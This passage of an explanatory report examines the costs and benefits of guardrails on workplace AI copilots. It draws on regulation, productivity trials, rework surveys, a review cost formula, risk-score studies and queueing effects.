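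Some duties already apply to lower tiers. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Act's transparency rules have generally applied since August 2, 2026. They include designing chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. Companies must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amended Act does not require them to guarantee a particular level of understanding.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers automated hiring tools whose score outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human conclusion. The employer must obtain an independent bias audit no more than a year before using the tool, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. If the tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio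 for women is 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so much of the pressure to improve comes from publishing the results. The law doesn't cover tools that only contribute to a decision, though the EU rules may cover some of them.

### How many companies follow such procedures?

Surveys provide only indirect evidence of how companies choose and combine guardrails. Business Standard reports on a 2026 study of 500 companies by Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks, and 16% had deployed agents across the whole company. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys sells IT services, so it has a commercial interest in helping companies overcome these obstacles. The figures suggest that many companies keep agents away from high-tier work, but they don't show how many assign tiers,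 release in stages or retest after an update.

A written policy is also a poor measure of what employees do. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which more than 44% reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne ran the survey with funding from KPMG, which sells advice on AI governance.

Neither set of figures links such procedures to fewer accidents. It would be hard to establish that link from companies' own reports, because a company that monitors its copilot will find errors that a careless one never records. A fairer comparison would run the same planted errors through the systems of companies with and without these procedures. The evidence is firmer for single guardrails, such as the software checks that Palumbo and colleagues switched on and off, but it cannot show how much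 a full programme of tiers, staged release and retesting adds.

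## How much of the time saved do guardrails use up?

Testing, reviewing and monitoring a copilot take staff time. The leading productivity studies don't compare the same copilot with and without its guardrails, so they don't directly measure how much time the guardrails use up. A company can still estimate this from the time a copilot saves, the time people spend checking and correcting its work, and the cost of the errors that remain.

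### Measured savings in customer service

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support employees while a software company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Employees with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced staff, while the most skilled became slightly faster and the quality of their conversations fell a little. Employees could edit or ignore every suggestion, so the 15% gain is net of the time they spent reading suggestions.

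A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 first-year customer-service employees at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Alibaba gave about half of them, chosen at random, an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds in an average chat of nearly eight minutes. Many employees seldom used it, and using it shortened chats by an estimated 4.1%.

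Customers gave slightly higher ratings to employees who had the assistant, but were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. For the fifth of employees who had the best ratings beforehand, ratings fell and more customers came back.

Random assignment makes the Alibaba result more reliable for its own setting, but the gain was small because the chats were short and followed standard procedures, and employees already had a searchable library of replies. Chat length is also an imperfect measure of labour, because employees handled two or three chats at once and spent about as long typing as before. The experiment ran in early 2024, so a current assistant might save more.

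### Self-reported savings in offices

Few employers time office work, so most studies ask employees to estimate how much time they saved. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 UK government employees and found an average saving of 26 minutes a day. Respondents chose one of several ranges, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the researchers averaged the midpoints.

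The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues without a licence, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The comparison group strengthens the estimate, but both groups reported their own times. Staff also got licences by volunteering or being nominated by a colleague, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented among users.

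The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) measured time savings more strictly. Staff recorded each task in a diary, and the researchers counted time as lost if the user discarded Copilot's output or did the task only because Copilot was available. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6 hours. The researchers also timed 11 people on set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and scored the accuracy of their work out of 5.

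| Task | Saving reported in diaries | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 48 minutes | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 and 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 and 4.0 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 36 minutes | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Making slides | None | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 and 5.0 |

The diaries and the timed tests gave similar results for summaries but not for data analysis, where Copilot users were slower and less accurate in the tests. So few people took part that the timings may reflect differences in skill. Time alone is also a poor measure, because Copilot users finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner but their work was much less accurate.

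The department found no robust evidence that the time saved raised productivity, although it collected little data on the question. Both departments took part in the cross-government trial, so the three evaluations are not fully independent.

Other studies of office work find savings of a similar size. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a survey in which users' working time fell by 3.8% on average, or about 18 minutes in an eight-hour day, but roughly half of them saved almost nothing. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a six-month field experiment in 66 firms, in which employees with a generative AI tool saved about two hours a week on email.

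### Time lost to correcting AI-written work

Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, surveyed 3,200 employees and managers in November 2025. According to HCAMag's *AI productivity gains offset by rework costs, study finds*, they spent about 37% of the time they saved with AI correcting, clarifying or rewriting its output.

Often one person saves time and another loses it. Fortune (2025) reports on a survey of 1,150 US employees about "workslop", meaning poor AI-generated work that a colleague passes on. In the previous month, 40% had received some, and each case took almost two hours to deal with. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described colleagues who left the checking to the recipient.

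These are recollections, and people remember irritating documents better than adequate ones. Rework also results mostly from errors, not guardrails. If the sender spends five minutes finding a mistake that would have taken up two hours of a colleague's time, the review saves the company time even though it makes the copilot look slower.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives the example of two analysts who receive the same AI draft, which contains two wrong figures. One corrects them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it uncorrected after six. The second analyst appears to save 28 minutes, but somebody still has to find the wrong figures and deal with any problems they have caused.

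Review alone can use up much of the potential saving. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, compares the time an expert needs to do a task with the time needed to review a model's attempt and redo it if it fails. According to Lijo, OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks about 100 times as fast as experts, but the paper reports a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 once review and repair are included. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were good, which means that reviewing takes about 28% as long as doing the task. Newer models reduce repair time but not review time. The test leaves out the time that companies spend reviewing human work, which makes the models' advantage look smaller than it is.

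### Where guardrails add costs

Guardrails use up time or money in five main ways:

- Review takes an employee's time for every item she checks, including the correct ones.
- Wrongful blocks leave someone to release harmless text. The filter in the earlier example wrongly blocked 49 of the retailer's 1,000 daily replies. At two minutes each, releasing them would take about 100 minutes a day, or six seconds per reply sent.
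- Delay mostly affects the customer. Automatic filters usually add a few seconds at most, but a refund that needs approval may wait until a supervisor is free.
- Maintenance includes reviewing permissions, updating rules and rerunning tests. It costs almost as much for 100 requests a day as for 10,000, so it weighs most heavily on small deployments.
- Postponed deployment costs whatever the copilot would have saved in the meantime. If that is $1,000 a day, a delay of 90 days costs $90,000.

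Unclear rules reduce the time saved without adding protection. Some staff in the Department for Business and Trade trial did not know what the policy allowed and used Copilot less than they could have. The Government Digital Service also found that worries about sensitive data reduced the benefits in a minority of cases. A short list of permitted uses would probably recover some of the lost time without weakening any guardrail.

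### When is it worth reviewing an email?

A company can compare the costs and benefits of review with a simple formula for the value of a copilot on one task:

V = S − R − e × L × (1 − c)

Here S is the value of the time saved, R is the cost of review, e is the copilot's error rate, L is the average loss from an uncaught error, and c is the share of errors that review catches.

Suppose the retailer's copilot drafts emails to customers. Each draft saves $3.00 of an employee's time and costs $0.90 to review. Drafts contain an error 4% of the time, reviewers catch 70% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $40. These figures are invented, and 70% is fairly high given how many planted errors reviewers missed in experiments.

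Without review, the expected loss per email is 4% of $40, or $1.60, which leaves a net value of $1.40. Full review costs $0.90 per email but cuts the expected loss to $0.48, which raises the net value to $1.62.

The retailer could also review only the riskiest quarter of its emails. If that quarter contains 80% of the errors, reviewers catch 70% of those, or 56% of all errors. The average review cost falls to about $0.23 per email and the expected loss is $0.70, so the value rises to $2.07.

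| Loss per uncaught error | No review | Full review | Review of the riskiest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.60 | $1.98 | $2.60 |
| $40 | $1.40 | $1.62 | $2.07 |
| $400 | −$13.00 | −$2.70 | −$4.27 |

At $400 per error, all three options lose money. Full review loses the least, because catching the errors in the apparently safe emails saves more than reviewing those emails costs.

The formula still leaves out the errors employees make when they write emails without a copilot. These have to be subtracted because they would have happened anyway. If 1% of emails written without a copilot contain an error of the same kind, the correction adds $0.40 to the value of every option at $40 per error. At $400 per error, it adds $4.00, and full review goes from a loss of $2.70 to a gain of $1.30, while the other two options still lose money. A company that doesn't know its staff's error rate could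 therefore reject a copilot that would have improved its service.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding whether to review each case. Review is worthwhile if the chance of an error is greater than r + R/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, R is the cost of the review and L is the cost of an error. In the email example, reviewers miss 30% of errors, so the chance of an error must be greater than R/(c × L), where c is the share of errors they catch. This threshold is 3.2% if an error costs $40. Emails in the riskiest quarter contain an error 12.8% of the time and the rest about 1.1%, so only the riskiest quarter is worth reviewing. If an error costs $400, the threshold falls to 0.32% and both groups are worth reviewing.

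Losses and review costs differ between tasks, so the same limit cannot suit them all. An email that promises compensation may need a review even when the model's confidence is very high, while one that confirms a delivery date may be safe to send without review at low confidence.

Reviewers also choose how long to look, which the formula ignores. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to reveal an error. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute costs more than the loss it is likely to prevent. In this theory, a better AI model lets the reviewer stop sooner but leaves about as many errors in the finished work, until the model is good enough for the company to skip the check.

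The theory also predicts that a reviewer who trusts the copilot too much will be faster and miss more errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each draft against company filings. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when given the true rate. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond, but it is a reason to test a supplier's accuracy figure on the company's own work before quoting it to reviewers.

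### Can software find the riskiest quarter?

Selective review needs a risk score that ranks wrong answers as riskier than right ones. If the retailer picked a quarter of its emails to review at random, it would catch only 17.5% of errors, and each email would be worth about $1.46 instead of $2.07. But an imperfect score can be enough. At $40 per error, selective review beats full review as long as the chosen quarter contains more than about 40% of the errors.

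Some confidence scores do rank errors well. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested a component trained to estimate whether an answer is correct. It passed 62% of answers without review, and 95% of those were right. Of the answers left for people to review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. The published figures imply that the 38% of answers left for review contained about 84% of the errors. This ranking is useful but probably weaker than the one assumed in the email example.

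A second model acting as judge did far worse in the same test. It gave so few distinct scores that only 0.5% of answers could skip review at the 95% target. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) found that some models' statements of confidence ranked their errors no better than chance, or in reverse. With a reversed score, reviewers would check the emails least likely to contain errors.

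Like a content filter's score, a risk score can rank errors usefully even if its stated percentages are wrong, as *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. The retailer could test the ranking by having staff check a few hundred emails from across the range of scores. It should keep checking a small random sample afterwards, because if reviewers see only high-risk emails, nobody will notice when errors start to appear among the others.

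High error rates also make published scores look more useful than they may be for routine emails. In a finance test in *Pinocchio* (2026), reviewing the riskiest half of the answers caught 83% of the errors, but the method had put 59% of the answers in its lowest tier, where only about 12% were correct. The retailer would need to test separately how well such a method finds the 4% of emails that contain an error.

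### What an average hides

An average loss of $40 per error could come from 99 errors that cost $10 each and one, such as a leaked address, that costs $3,010. With 1,000 emails a day and full review, about 12 errors a day would get through, so in that case the retailer should expect a $3,010 loss roughly every eight working days. A risk score trained mainly on the common $10 errors might rank the expensive one as safe. The retailer can review every email that contains personal data or promises money, whatever its score.

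Average working time can also mislead. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the mathematics of queues to show that a copilot can reduce the average work per request and still make customers wait longer. For one team handling requests that arrive at random, the average wait before work begins is

W = λ × q / [2 × (1 − λ × m)],

where λ is the number of requests per minute, m is the average work per request, and q is the average of the squared working times. Squaring gives long cases much more weight.

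Suppose three requests arrive each hour and each takes ten minutes by hand, with an average wait of five minutes. With a copilot, each request takes three minutes to review, but one in 20 comes back and needs another 100 minutes of work. The average work per request falls from ten minutes to eight, but the average wait rises to about 22 minutes because everyone behind a long case has to wait for it. When staff are almost overloaded, at nearly six requests an hour, the copilot would instead cut the average wait from about four hours to about two.

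Bartolucci and Vivo also find that reviewers rationally check less when their workload is highest, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. Their results come from a model, not workplace data, but a company can look for both effects by tracking the longest waits and the errors caught on busy days.

The formula can also leave out harm to customers. Suppose the copilot wrongly tells a customer that she can't return a faulty $60 kettle, and she gives up. The retailer loses nothing that day and saves the refund, so its accounts would show a loss close to zero. If it used that number for L, it would conclude that such emails aren't worth reviewing. L should include the customer's $60 and her wasted time, even if she never complains.

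### Do guardrails slow adoption or make it possible?

In July 2026, CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, reported that 66% of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot deployments because they feared exposing confidential SharePoint data. Among senior executives, 73% reported a delay or cancellation for this reason, compared with 60% of managers. CoreView surveyed 279 people responsible for IT, security and infrastructure, 86% of them in the United States.

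CoreView was promoting a product that finds and corrects overshared files, so it benefits if companies think the problem is urgent. Its figure also combines cancellations with delays of any length. Despite the hesitation, nearly 70% of the Fortune 500 use Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of how people use Copilot Chat. Both figures can be true, because a company may deploy Copilot after a delay or give it to only a few hundred employees.

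One view is that guardrails slow adoption. Companies have to check who can open which files, and 63% of organisations in CoreView's survey put off or limited such reviews because they take too long. Meanwhile, employees go without a useful tool or use an unapproved one that the company can't monitor.

Others argue instead that companies would not deploy copilots at all without guardrails. CoreView's chief executive, Simon Azzopardi, argues that once a company has corrected its file permissions, Copilot "becomes a productivity decision". In *Security and Governance*, an analysis from the research firm Gartner, Ryan and Roth (2025) call security and governance the keys to "unlocking" Copilot. They were advising Microsoft's partners, who can sell that work.

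The disagreement depends on what a company would do without the guardrail. If errors cost $10, it might reasonably launch the copilot anyway, in which case full review lowers the value of each email from $2.60 to $1.98. If errors cost $400 and staff make some themselves, full review is the only one of the three options worth launching, so without it the company would miss the whole gain of $1.30 per email.

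The delay also depends partly on the order of work. If the retailer hides its most sensitive sites first, it can let a small group of employees use Copilot while it corrects the remaining permissions. Someone may have saved a copy of the payroll file on a site that nobody thought to hide, so the retailer should search for such copies before the first employee gets access.
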